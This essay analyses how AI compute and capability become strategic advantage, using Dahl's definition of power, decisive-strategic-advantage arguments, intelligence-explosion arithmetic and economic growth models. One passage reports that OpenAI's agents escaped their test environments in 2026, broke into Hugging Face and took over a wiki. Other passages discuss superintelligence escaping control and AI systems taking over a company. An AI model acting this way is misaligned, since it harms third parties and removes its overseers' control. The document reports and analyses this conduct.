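# How compute and AI capability translate into strategic advantage

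## What compute, capability and power mean

Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Capability is what a model can do, as shown in tests or finished work. Governments and AI companies spend very large sums on both, and many expect strategic advantage in return, meaning a greater ability to get what they want when others resist. Scholars, officials and the companies disagree about how much advantage the spending produces. Some of the disagreement comes from confusing a resource with its effect.

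At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps statistics on the industry. Anyone with good enough sales records can establish this without knowing what other companies or governments want or could do instead. Chips, money and weapons are all power resources, things an actor can use to influence others. Whether a resource can get another government to change a policy depends on the relationship between the two, because the other government has its own aims and options. *Power analysis* (Guzzini, 2010), a survey of how scholars of international relations use the concept of power, gives the example of a state that owns weapons of mass destruction but finds them of little help in getting another state to change its monetary policy.

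### Training and running models

Developers use compute both to train AI models and to run them. During training, thousands of chips process large amounts of data for weeks or months and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Running the model takes compute for as long as people use it, because each answer requires new computation. AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks in many steps using software tools, need a great deal of it. The owner of a data centre therefore has to divide its chips between training a better model and running more copies of the current one.

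Even American companies had spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, the most capable of their time, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). The rest went to research, deployment to customers and other uses. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim compares this to a manufacturer with fewer production lines, which can still make a flagship product but not as many of them. He therefore expected Chinese developers to match American models within the year. That looks too early, since ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* still put them six to seven months behind in December 2026. But his point about quantity still holds. A country short of chips can come close to the best model and still be unable to run it on anything like the same scale.

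*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates the advantage from both uses of compute. A leading American laboratory with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast, if their models were equally capable. The gain in speed is smaller than the difference in compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The number of AI workers a country can run scales more directly with compute. Parrack estimates that the United States, with about nine times China's compute, could run roughly nine times as many AI workers, even if its models were no better. Both estimates are rough, and the second measures the number of copies rather than how much they accomplish, which also depends on how much useful work there is for each additional copy to do.

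Running models also helps developers train better ones. Developers now use copies of a model to do AI research, which helps them build its successor, and revenue from a model's customers helps pay for training the next one. A company that devotes most of its chips to running models may therefore still be working on better ones.

### From compute to outcome

For an owner's chips to lead to an outcome the owner wants, someone has to turn the compute into capability, put that capability to use, influence another actor by doing so, and thereby bring about the outcome. Any of these steps can fail, even if the earlier ones succeed.

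The owner of compute may never turn it into capability itself. Epoch AI estimates that the top frontier laboratories together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and several of them rent what they use. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. A rival can also gain capability without matching the leader's compute. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind American developers, roughly twice the actual gap, if they could not follow them. Following includes distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), copying efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven, and theft.

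Capability may also go unused. Parrack counts a cancelled release among the setbacks that delayed OpenAI by weeks or months in 2026. A model that stays inside the laboratory doesn't help the country's factories or armed forces. Even when a model is on general sale, firms and ministries have to reorganise their work around it. For this reason, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* separates the race into compute, models and applications, and a country can lead in one and trail in another. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the United States ahead in compute and models, but describes China's efforts to integrate AI throughout its economy as better coordinated.

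A government that uses AI to speed up its hospitals and tax offices may gain a great deal without influencing any other government. To gain influence, it has to do something other governments respond to, such as offering access to its models, threatening to withdraw that access or demonstrating a new weapon. The think tank CNAS (2025) expects the nation that leads in deploying compute worldwide to have "critical leverage" over the rules and norms for its use. Anthropic, itself a party to the competition, likewise infers from the democracies' lead in compute that they will lead in AI and be able to shape the rules. Both are predictions about what other governments will do, and they depend on those governments' alternatives, since a government with a second supplier can buy chips from the first without adopting the rules it favors.

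Finally, influence may not produce the desired outcome. Suppose a government persuades an ally to stop selling chipmaking machines to a rival. The government has influenced the ally, but if the rival then builds its own machines, the government still does not have what it wanted.

A claim that compute gives a country power can be tested only if its proponent states beforehand which actor should give way, on what matter, and by what means. Otherwise, if a country with most of the world's compute does not get what it wants, the proponent can always reply that it used its compute badly. Some scholars explained the United States' defeat in Vietnam in a similar way, as a "conversion failure" in which the country had military resources but lacked the will to use them. Guzzini objects that such an explanation can reconcile any outcome with any distribution of resources.

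### Dahl's definition of power

A standard definition of power in political science comes from Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), which proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. In Dahl's example, a man on a street corner "commands" drivers to keep to the right. They do, but nobody would say he has power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who diverts the same drivers into a side street does have power over them.

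A full statement of someone's power, for Dahl, has four parts:

- The base is everything A can exploit to affect B's behaviour. For an American president dealing with the Senate, it includes the veto and the right to hand out posts.
- The means are what A does with the base, for instance threatening the veto or promising a judgeship.
- The scope is the set of responses A can obtain from B, such as passing or killing a bill.
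- The amount is how much more likely A's action makes the response.

Dahl calls the base inert. It alters nobody's behaviour until someone exploits it, and he classes studies of a nation's war potential as studies of the base of its power. A count of AI chips belongs in the same class. (Dahl also uses "domain" as another word for the base. Later writers generally keep that word for the actors whom A can influence, and "scope" for the matters in which A can influence them.)

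He expresses the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

M = p1 − p2

Here p1 is the probability that B responds in a given way if A acts, and p2 is the probability of the same response if A does not act. Dahl's example is a student named Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his teacher politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at one in a hundred, M is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0, and the teacher has no power over Jones's holiday reading by that means. If the teacher then threatens to fail him in the course and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The teacher had the right to fail Jones in both cases, but it affected the chance only when he invoked it.

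M can run from 1, where B always does what B would never have done otherwise, down to −1. Dahl admits that negative values sound odd, and gives the example of a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay at home and mow the lawn. Similarly, a state's threat has a negative M if it makes the other side more determined. The measure does not depend on what A intended, but A's action must come before B's response and there must be some connection between the two. Checking the timing can show that power was attributed to the wrong person. Dahl imagines a company president whose announcements are always obeyed immediately, but an investigator finds that the head of the sales department proposed each policy to him first.

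The formula fits AI with little adjustment. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal warns that technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. In a tax dispute, the base is the firm's control of the service, the means is the threat to withdraw it, and the scope is the state's tax law. To use invented figures, if the state has a 20% chance of dropping the tax without a threat and a 70% chance with one, M is 0.5. If the state has access to a good open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download and run, and enough chips to run it, the threat might raise the chance only to 30%. M would then fall to 0.1, even though the firm owns the same chips and models as before.

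The example also suggests why compute is a poor substitute for M for comparing actors. Resources differ in fungibility, which is how readily a resource that works in one setting works in another. The political scientist David Baldwin built much of his work on this point. Dahl accepted that M can rank two actors only where their targets and the responses they seek are comparable.

### Who holds the advantage

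In Dahl's definition of power, A may be a state, a company or, conceivably, an AI system. A claim such as "America leads in AI" leaves unclear which of them benefits.

A state rarely owns much of the compute that commentators credit to it. Epoch AI warns that its figure for China covers chips sold to companies based there and does not imply that the government owns them. To use such chips, a state has to command the companies, buy from them or persuade them, so its advantage abroad depends partly on its power at home. Segal thinks the Chinese Communist Party is clearly in charge of its technology firms, although their interests do not always match the state's. He sees no settled balance between government and companies in the United States. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons while the armed forces were using Anthropic's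 Claude model in operations against Iran.

A company can have an advantage over governments as well as competitors. Segal compares the more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The laboratories also understand their models better than regulators do, which gives them a say in rules that officials then announce as their own. But a laboratory that rents its chips has suppliers who could put pressure on it.

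The hardest case is an AI system that itself holds power. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has named two major risks: that people lose control of AI systems, and that too much power gathers in the hands of one person or company. In the first, the AI system would hold the power. Dahl restricted his actors to human beings and human groups, so his definition as written excludes AI systems, although one could calculate M for anything whose actions change what people do. There is some evidence that AI agents act against their developers' wishes. Parrack recounts that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over a German software wiki as a message board. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. These intrusions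 were serious, but they fall well short of a lasting ability to direct governments or companies. Most of the evidence on compute, leads and influence concerns states and companies.

### Four views

One view is that a lead in capability becomes decisive, which Donald Trump put as "whoever wins AI wins", a line Kumari quotes. A second view, held by Parrack among others, puts the quantity of compute first. A third puts wide adoption first. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. For those who put adoption first, much depends on whether that condition holds. The fourth view, which follows Dahl and Baldwin, is that power exists only in a relationship and a context,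 so no stock of chips or models is an advantage in general. The four views disagree about how long a lead lasts, which contests the better model wins, whether the owners of AI can command the people and firms they depend on, and how well rivals can resist.

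## The view that a lead in capability becomes decisive

People who hold this view expect that whoever first builds sufficiently capable AI will be able to overpower everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that an actor has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that those who want the United States to race for such an advantage seldom use his term. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, speaks of "robust military superiority", which is a weaker claim because a country can have the strongest armed forces in the world and still have to bargain with most other countries.

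Bostrom's definition describes an ability, which an actor might be too cautious or scrupulous to use. The definition also makes Dahl's questions about domain and scope almost redundant, because an actor able to dominate the whole world could influence anybody in nearly any matter. A claim that an actor has this ability therefore needs much stronger evidence than a claim that it can influence chip exports or a tax law.

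*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". In this view, AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, after which even a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader applies its AI to weapons and industry, and can then easily disarm its rivals, or threaten to, and shut down their AI programmes. The doctrine assumes that the leader keeps control of its own AI. Others accept much of the argument but expect superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human minds in every field, to escape its makers' control, leaving no country with the advantage.

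### AI that does AI research

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts his 1965 argument that a machine more intelligent than any person would also be better at designing intelligent machines, so each machine could build a better successor. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" of rapid, self-reinforcing improvement.

Bostrom put the same thought as a ratio:

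speed of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the next improvement is to make. While people do the research, effort grows about as fast as budgets and staff. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of Bostrom's argument written for an online reading group, describes a "crossover" after which much of the effort comes from the AI itself. Each improvement then adds to the effort behind the next. Bostrom also thought recalcitrance would probably fall during this period, so he expected a fast or moderately fast takeoff.

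A lead that looks small today could matter a great deal in such a period. Suppose a rival always reaches the leader's capability L months later, and capability doubles every d months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d). With a lead of seven months, close to ChinaTalk's estimate for American over Chinese developers, the gap is:

| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability relative to the rival's |
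|---|---|
| 7 months | 2 times |
| 4 months | 3.4 times |
| 2 months | 11 times |
| 1 month | 128 times |

The rival is seven months behind in every row of the table. If capability kept doubling every four months, the leader would stay 3.4 times as capable as the rival. This ratio grows if the doubling time shrinks by a larger factor than the rival's lag does, and it grows as steeply as the table shows only if the lag stays at seven months.

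In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even in a "soft takeoff", a transition like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times as fast. A few months later he realized that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, and had underestimated how hard it is to keep a lead in time while progress speeds up. He explained the mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

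In Kokotajlo's model, several projects discover ideas, and the more ideas a project can already use, the faster it discovers new ones. Each project can hoard its discoveries or share them with everyone. If every project hoards everything, the leader's stock of extra ideas grows, but its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating one after the other onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. If the leader instead makes only a tenth of its new discoveries in-house and takes the rest from public research, its lead in time shrinks. In the analogy, a strong wind is pushing both cars, and the second car follows the first by less and less than three seconds.

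Suppose a rival is 70 ideas behind the leader and gains 10 ideas a month from public research, so it is seven months behind. If 40 ideas double a model's capability, the doubling time is four months and the leader's model is 3.4 times as capable, as in the table. Public research then speeds up tenfold, to 100 ideas a month, while the number of ideas the leader keeps to itself grows from 70 to 90. The rival is now less than one month behind, and the leader's model is about 4.8 times as capable. If the rival were still seven months behind, the leader's model would be about 185,000 times as capable.

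Kokotajlo later wrote, "My original argument was wrong." He still thought a decisive advantage was possible if research became concentrated, and guessed that a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to gain one. Whether the leader's gap grows therefore depends on how much of its progress it makes itself and keeps secret.

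So far AI developers have not kept many secrets for long. In an essay called *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project says that companies learn from one another's papers, products and departing staff, which keeps the big American and Chinese companies within a year or so of each other. The group still expected a short American lead to be enough to win. In its scenario, China stays three to six months behind through 2028, despite stealing American algorithms and finished models, and AI begins to transform AI research in 2027 and 2028. China would not yet be making advanced chips in quantity. The group expected China to reach that point in the early 2030s if the United States kept enforcing its export controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforced them well. The forecast of an American win therefore depends as much on timing as on the size of the lead, and the group conceded that China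 would be in a strong position if an intelligence explosion came in the 2030s.

### How much AI can speed up research

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a thousand brilliant AI researchers sharing one data centre will spend much of their time waiting to use it. The AI Futures Project modelled an extreme case in which AI systems, each as productive as the best human researchers, enlarge the pool of research talent a thousandfold. In the model, progress became only 25 times as fast. The group found some support for this in its estimate that OpenAI spent six times as much on compute as on labour.

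Parrack similarly estimates that 3.5 times the compute would make research 1.9 times as fast. In both cases, the gain in speed is roughly the square root of the increase in resources. Both figures come from models, so the resemblance is weak evidence, but it would be surprising if research faced no such limits at all.

A 25-fold speedup is still large. A leader who had such AI researchers for seven months before its rival did, and kept up that speed, would make more than 14 years of progress at the previous pace. The shortage of compute therefore slows the research route but does not block it. Rising recalcitrance could block it. Kokotajlo believes that later ideas in a field are harder to find than early ones. If the difficulty grows faster than AI adds effort, each doubling takes longer, and the leader's lead in capability shrinks even if its lead in time does not.

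According to Amadori and colleagues, believers in the dominance doctrine reply that AI will ease the chip shortage by designing better chips and speeding up their production. Better designs would help, but making the most advanced chips requires lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML has built. The AI Futures Project expects China to need many years to reproduce these machines. An AI system might shorten that time, but it would still need factories, precision parts and time to find out what works.

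AI already helps with AI research, but that alone does not make research self-accelerating. Suppose a project's time is split equally between people's work and running experiments. If AI did four-fifths of the people's work instantly, the project would take 60% of the original time, making research about 1.7 times as fast. A developer could then truthfully say that AI does most of its research work, even though its research is less than twice as fast as before. One such speed-up would shorten a four-month doubling time to 2.4 months and widen a seven-month lead from 3.4 times to about 7.6 times, but the lead would then stay at that size. An explosion requires each new model to speed up research by more than the last one did.

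Capabilities have improved faster in recent years. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Amadori and colleagues cite its early finding that this length doubled every seven months, but METR's figures from January 2026 show a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. Either self-acceleration or the enormous increase in money and chips over the same years would produce this pattern, and measuring task length cannot distinguish between them. Better evidence would come from laboratories comparing their rate of progress with and without AI help, using the same compute and staff, and repeating the comparison with each new model.

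### From research to weapons

The best-known argument for the military step comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night. He says they could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the scale of such a change with the last century's inventions, which include jet aircraft, radar, stealth technology, reconnaissance satellites and the atomic bomb.

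Aschenbrenner then uses the 1991 Gulf War to judge how large a technological lead has to be to decide a war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, with roughly as many troops and tanks as the coalition or more, and had plenty of time to dig in. The coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive.

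His figure of a century in a decade means that research runs ten times as fast as it did in the twentieth century. At that pace, a lead of two to three years equals the coalition's 20-to-30-year lead over Iraq, but a lead of one year equals only ten years, and seven months about six. For seven months to equal 20 to 30 years, military research would have to run 34 to 51 times as fast as it used to. That is more than the 25-fold speedup the AI Futures Project estimated for AI research from a thousandfold increase in talent.

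Kokotajlo reasoned similarly. He thought that a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world at some points since the Industrial Revolution, and conjectured that the necessary lead shrinks in proportion to the speed of progress. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, the necessary lead would be 0.3 to 3 years. Naval history gives this some support, since iron-hulled steamships made the great wooden fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years. Kokotajlo later admitted that the range was a guess and said he would like to see data showing that the necessary lead had shrunk as innovation sped up.

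A lead in research also differs from a lead in weapons. The coalition already had large numbers of guided bombs in service and crews trained to use them. When a laboratory has only the design for a better missile, someone must still build a prototype, test it, correct what fails, manufacture the missile and train soldiers to use it. Factories and test ranges limit how fast most of this can happen. If the rival steals or reinvents the design before the leader has built the weapon in quantity, the leader loses part of its lead before it can use it.

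Aschenbrenner replies that robots would automate industry as well as research, so the leader could produce drones by the billion and interceptors by the million. He also suggests that a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, even before anyone had rebuilt an industry, because the first superintelligences could shut down an opponent's forces by hacking or equip small drone swarms to kill its leaders. Robot factories would take time to build, however, which would delay the advantage described in the first reply. The second reply doesn't depend on those factories, but it does depend on the opponent's forces being vulnerable to attacks that nobody has yet carried out. Aschenbrenner also claims that superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear deterrent, an outcome that rivals would have strong reasons to prevent.

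He grants that nobody knows the limits of science or the many frictions that could slow things down, but he still finds it clear that older armed forces would be "hopelessly outclassed" within years. He also had a financial interest in this thesis, since he was raising millions of dollars at the time for an investment fund based on it, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

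### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anybody. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could grow until its economy was far larger than all the others combined. He calls the essay speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

Countries' output has long grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times as large in a hundred years. Davidson thinks AGI could change this. A country cannot now turn extra output into extra workers at will, but with AGI and robots it could. The extra workers would produce more output, which would pay for more workers, so the growth rate would rise as the economy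 grew. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

A simple formula for growth of this kind is

Y = c(T − t)^(−1/b)

where Y is output, t is the date, c sets the scale, and T is the date at which the formula gives infinite output. The number b is positive and determines how strongly growth responds to size. The growth rate at any moment is 1/(b(T − t)), so it rises as T comes nearer. In Davidson's own equation b is 1, which means that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

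Suppose a second country follows the same curve L years later. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's is

(1 + L/(T − t))^(1/b)

With b = 1 and a lag of one year, this gives:

| Years before T | Leader's output relative to the follower's | Time for the leader's output to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 times | 5 years |
| 2 | 1.5 times | 1 year |
| 1 | 2 times | 6 months |
| 0.1 | 11 times | 18 days |
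| 0.01 | 101 times | 2 days |

The lag stays at one year, but the ratio has no upper limit. A smaller b widens the gap. With b = 0.5, the leader would be 121 times as large at 0.1 years before T.

No economy can produce infinite output, so growth has to fall below the curve before T, and the size of the gap depends on when. Davidson has estimated that soon after AGI, physical capital would take about a year to double. If output did the same, a one-year lag would make the leader only 1.5 times as large as the follower. Ratios above ten require economies that double in weeks. Davidson thinks it plausible that technology would eventually allow this for machines and buildings as well as for thinking, but nobody has seen physical industry grow nearly that fast.

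Davidson adds that, because countries can trade, a country or trading bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States produces about 25%, and if everyone got AGI at the same time, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. He finds it plausible that a leader in AI could pass the halfway mark. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable increase would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

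No country is self-sufficient, either. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third. The leader would still be ahead, and if economies were doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover the loss. The leader might instead separate gradually, or use its strong position to negotiate trade on terms that preserved its lead. This argument relies on the fast growth it is meant to explain. At today's growth rates, hardly any government would accept such a loss to gain a larger share later.

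Davidson is least sure about the spread of technology. Followers can copy what a leader has to invent, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the twentieth century. Just by announcing o1, an early reasoning model, OpenAI made it easier for others to build something similar. Stopping this spread would take a large government effort and would mean forbidding American firms to make profitable sales abroad.

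Physical production makes it harder for the leader to outgrow other countries. AGI would give the United States abundant intellectual labour, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are elsewhere, so it would have to trade, and trade would spread its technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, for example, whose workers would use them to build better robots in Germany, and those robots would build the next generation there. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest only through a concerted effort to prevent this spread, for instance if the United States and its allies extended their controls on AI chips, or if a small group seized power and directed the whole economy towards that goal.

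Members of a dominant bloc would have another reason to hesitate before leaving other countries behind. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Countries that foresaw this might prefer that nobody start the process. Davidson doubts that this concern would stop a bloc with a strong common ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent its own regions from breaking away.

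The resources of space could make a temporary lead permanent. Once the leader reaches the limits of technology, its growth stops and the others catch up. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output had meanwhile taken 90% of the energy and materials in the solar system, the others could match its technology and still have only a tenth of the resources. It is unclear whether a country could take much more than its existing share. Rivals would see what was happening and might object, and Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis.

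Davidson also asks whether a company could do it, and thinks this is plausible but unlikely. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then would have to acquire more than half the world's physical capital before another company caught up. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion would have to double its holdings every month for nine months to reach $512 trillion. Davidson originally expected this not to happen because he estimated that each doubling would take a year, but he later thought it more plausible if AI had first greatly improved its own software. During those months, the company would also have to keep its government from taking it over, which the government would have strong reasons to do.

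### Sytsma's model of economic dominance

Davidson's curve shows what happens if the lag stays fixed, but does not predict whether it will. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for RAND, models the lead itself. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as one in which capability, deployment and investment reinforce one another, so that the gap keeps widening and the follower becomes less and less able to compete.

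Sytsma's model has two economies and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, in how intensively they use AI, and in hardware. Some versions also track a gap in capital. A better model leads to wider use, and the experience gained from wider use improves the model. The income from both pays for more hardware. The spread of technology to the follower and delays in new investment counteract this feedback. Sytsma examines four cases, which differ in whether capital adjusts quickly or slowly and whether hardware limits deployment. Because nobody knows how strong these effects are, he ran thousands of simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges.

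A simpler system than his, with only two gaps, shows how the outcome can turn from one direction to the other. Let q be the gap in the quality of AI and u the gap in its use:

dq/dt = a·u − d·q

du/dt = e·q − m·u

Here a is how much a lead in use adds to the lead in quality, and e is how much a lead in quality adds to the lead in use. The rates at which the two gaps would close on their own are d and m. The gaps grow without limit if a × e is greater than d × m, and shrink to nothing if it is smaller. Suppose the quality gap would close by 30% a year on its own and the use gap by 20%, so d × m is 0.06. If a and e are both 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead keeps growing. The size of the original lead affects how long this takes, but not whether the gaps grow or shrink.

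Sytsma found the same division in his simulations. In some, slow investment and the spread of technology eroded the lead, and the economies converged. In others, the feedback passed a threshold, after which even a modest lead compounded into extreme dominance. He concludes that a decisive economic advantage is possible but not inevitable. The share of simulations that produce one depends on the parameter ranges he chose, so it isn't an estimate of how likely that outcome is in reality.

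In Sytsma's model, an intelligence explosion was enough to produce dominance but was not necessary, because wide use of AI and reinvestment of the profits could produce it without one. Sytsma agrees on this point with Davidson, whose feedback loop also runs through output and labour and does not require AI to improve itself. Both also find that the spread of technology can stop a leader from pulling away. They agree partly because of their assumptions. Davidson assumes that AGI automates physical as well as intellectual work, and Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly. If factories, hospitals and armies still need people for some of their work, the shortage of people limits what extra AI can add, and the feedback weakens.

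In Sytsma's model, acting while the gap is still small helps the follower much more than acting later. The follower can delay or avoid dominance that comes from deployment and reinvestment, but an intelligence explosion is generally hard to stop once under way. Sytsma therefore advises governments to track how fast deployment and hardware investment are growing and how much developers learn from deployment, as well as when models reach particular capabilities. He leaves out misuse, misaligned AI and loss of control, and describes the results as showing how such a competition might behave under idealised conditions, not as numerical forecasts.

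### How much intelligence is worth

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, has questioned whether even a very large lead in intelligence would be an overwhelming advantage. The most intelligent people in a country rarely run it. Getting what one wants usually takes money, political office, allies and other people's trust, which intelligence helps a person gain only slowly and in part. On some problems, a better mind can also improve little on a good one, as when the strength of a bridge limits how many tanks a general can send across it.

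In the 2014 discussion of Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, one of Bostrom's readers offered the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example of a decisive strategic advantage. The reader argued that a few hundred men with better technology had defeated millions twice, so luck was an unlikely explanation. Others answered that European diseases had contributed greatly to the conquest, and that large numbers of local people had joined the Spaniards, hoping to improve their own position. Kokotajlo replied some years later that this did not weaken the comparison, since an AI system would look for local allies too. It might advise one side in a human war and be in charge when the war ended.

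Kokotajlo's reply shows that a small force can win with other people's armies. But if Cortés won largely by recruiting the Aztecs' enemies, someone with the same weapons might have failed against a united empire. Superior technology helped him exploit existing divisions, and it is hard to tell from the weapons alone how much they contributed to the victory.

The atomic bomb, which only the United States had from 1945 until 1949, is a more recent test. One participant thought that a ruthless American government could have used the first bombs on Soviet cities and gone on to dominate the world. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and doubted that losing a few more cities would have broken it. Nobody can settle what would have happened, but the four-year American monopoly did not prevent the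 Soviet Union from building its own bomb. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, no small group within it could easily have done so.

She also asked why intelligence should grow explosively when money does not. People invest money to make more money, yet returns on investment usually grow at a steady rate. Someone replied that using intelligence to improve one's own mind would be a new kind of investment, and that the growth of the modern economy would have looked explosive to anyone living before it. This reply counters the claim that an explosion is impossible in principle, but it gives no reason to expect that improving one's own mind would cause one.

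Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. At ten thousand times, it would have only a modest fraction of world output. He also thought AI was better suited to production than to war, which takes large investments in people and equipment, so an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's. Another participant objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can control the right part of it, such as the armed forces of the northern hemisphere. Christiano accepted that a sudden change in what is valuable could have a similar effect. If AI research capacity unexpectedly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%.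 He thought this was not too likely, and expected that clearer communication and decision-making could make it much less likely.

According to Kokotajlo's review, Christiano later agreed that a major power could get far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He did not extend this claim to companies. Kokotajlo answered that he imagined a company taking over the government from within, through lobbying and activism made more effective by its technology, and had never pictured it fighting the American armed forces. He usually assumed that AI systems had already taken over the company.

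## The view that the quantity of compute matters most

A rival can copy a better model within months, but it has to build or buy its own data centres. People who put the quantity of compute first therefore value America's stock of chips above its lead in research. Parrack made this case on 29 October 2026 when assessing a safety proposal. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had called for "pacing the frontier" after that summer's break-ins by OpenAI's agents. Parrack uses the phrase to mean deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that laboratories use for it, while they go on deploying AI. He asked whether the United States could safely do this with China close behind. He concluded that it could, because it leads by only a few months in research but by years in compute, where its advantage is about 9 to 1.

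Distillation and theft could also suddenly erase much of the research lead. Parrack thinks the laboratories are not on track to secure themselves against a state, and that slower research would give them time to do so.

In Forethought's newsletter, Parrack credits Heim and the think tank IFP with earlier versions of the argument. Heim, writing for RAND in 2025, stressed economies of scale. A country with more compute can support more AI companies, try more approaches to research and reinvest each gain in efficiency across a larger industry. It can also sell AI services and chips abroad, which Heim counts as soft power.

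### What nine times the compute would buy

A simple formula fits Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast:

relative research speed = (relative compute)^a

where a is 1 if doubling the compute doubles the speed, and smaller if it does not. An exponent of about 0.5 gives his result, since 3.5^0.5 is 1.87.

Suppose an American laboratory has 3.5 units of compute for research and a Chinese one has 1. The American laboratory could cut its research to 2 units and still work 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese one. The cut would reduce its research compute by 43% but its speed by only a quarter, and would free 1.5 units for safety and security. This assumes that both laboratories have equally good models and researchers.

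The same exponent that keeps the loss from slowing down small also makes the compute advantage less valuable for research. With an exponent of 0.8, the American laboratory would start out 2.7 times as fast as its rival, but cutting its compute to 2 units would reduce its speed by 36%.

Parrack calls the nine-to-one advantage in AI labour "something of a floor". If China put half its compute into research and American laboratories matched that, he calculates, the United States would have 17 times as much left over for deployment. The result depends on what each side spends on research:

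| Compute spent on research | Left for deployment (US, China) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None on either side | 9 and 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Half a unit on each side | 8.5 and 0.5 | 17 to 1 |
| Half a unit in each of four American laboratories, half a unit in China | 7 and 0.5 | 14 to 1 |
| Half of each country's compute | 4.5 and 0.5 | 9 to 1 |

Parrack's arithmetic is right for a single American laboratory, but he writes that each frontier laboratory could match China's research. If four of them did so separately, the ratio would be 14.

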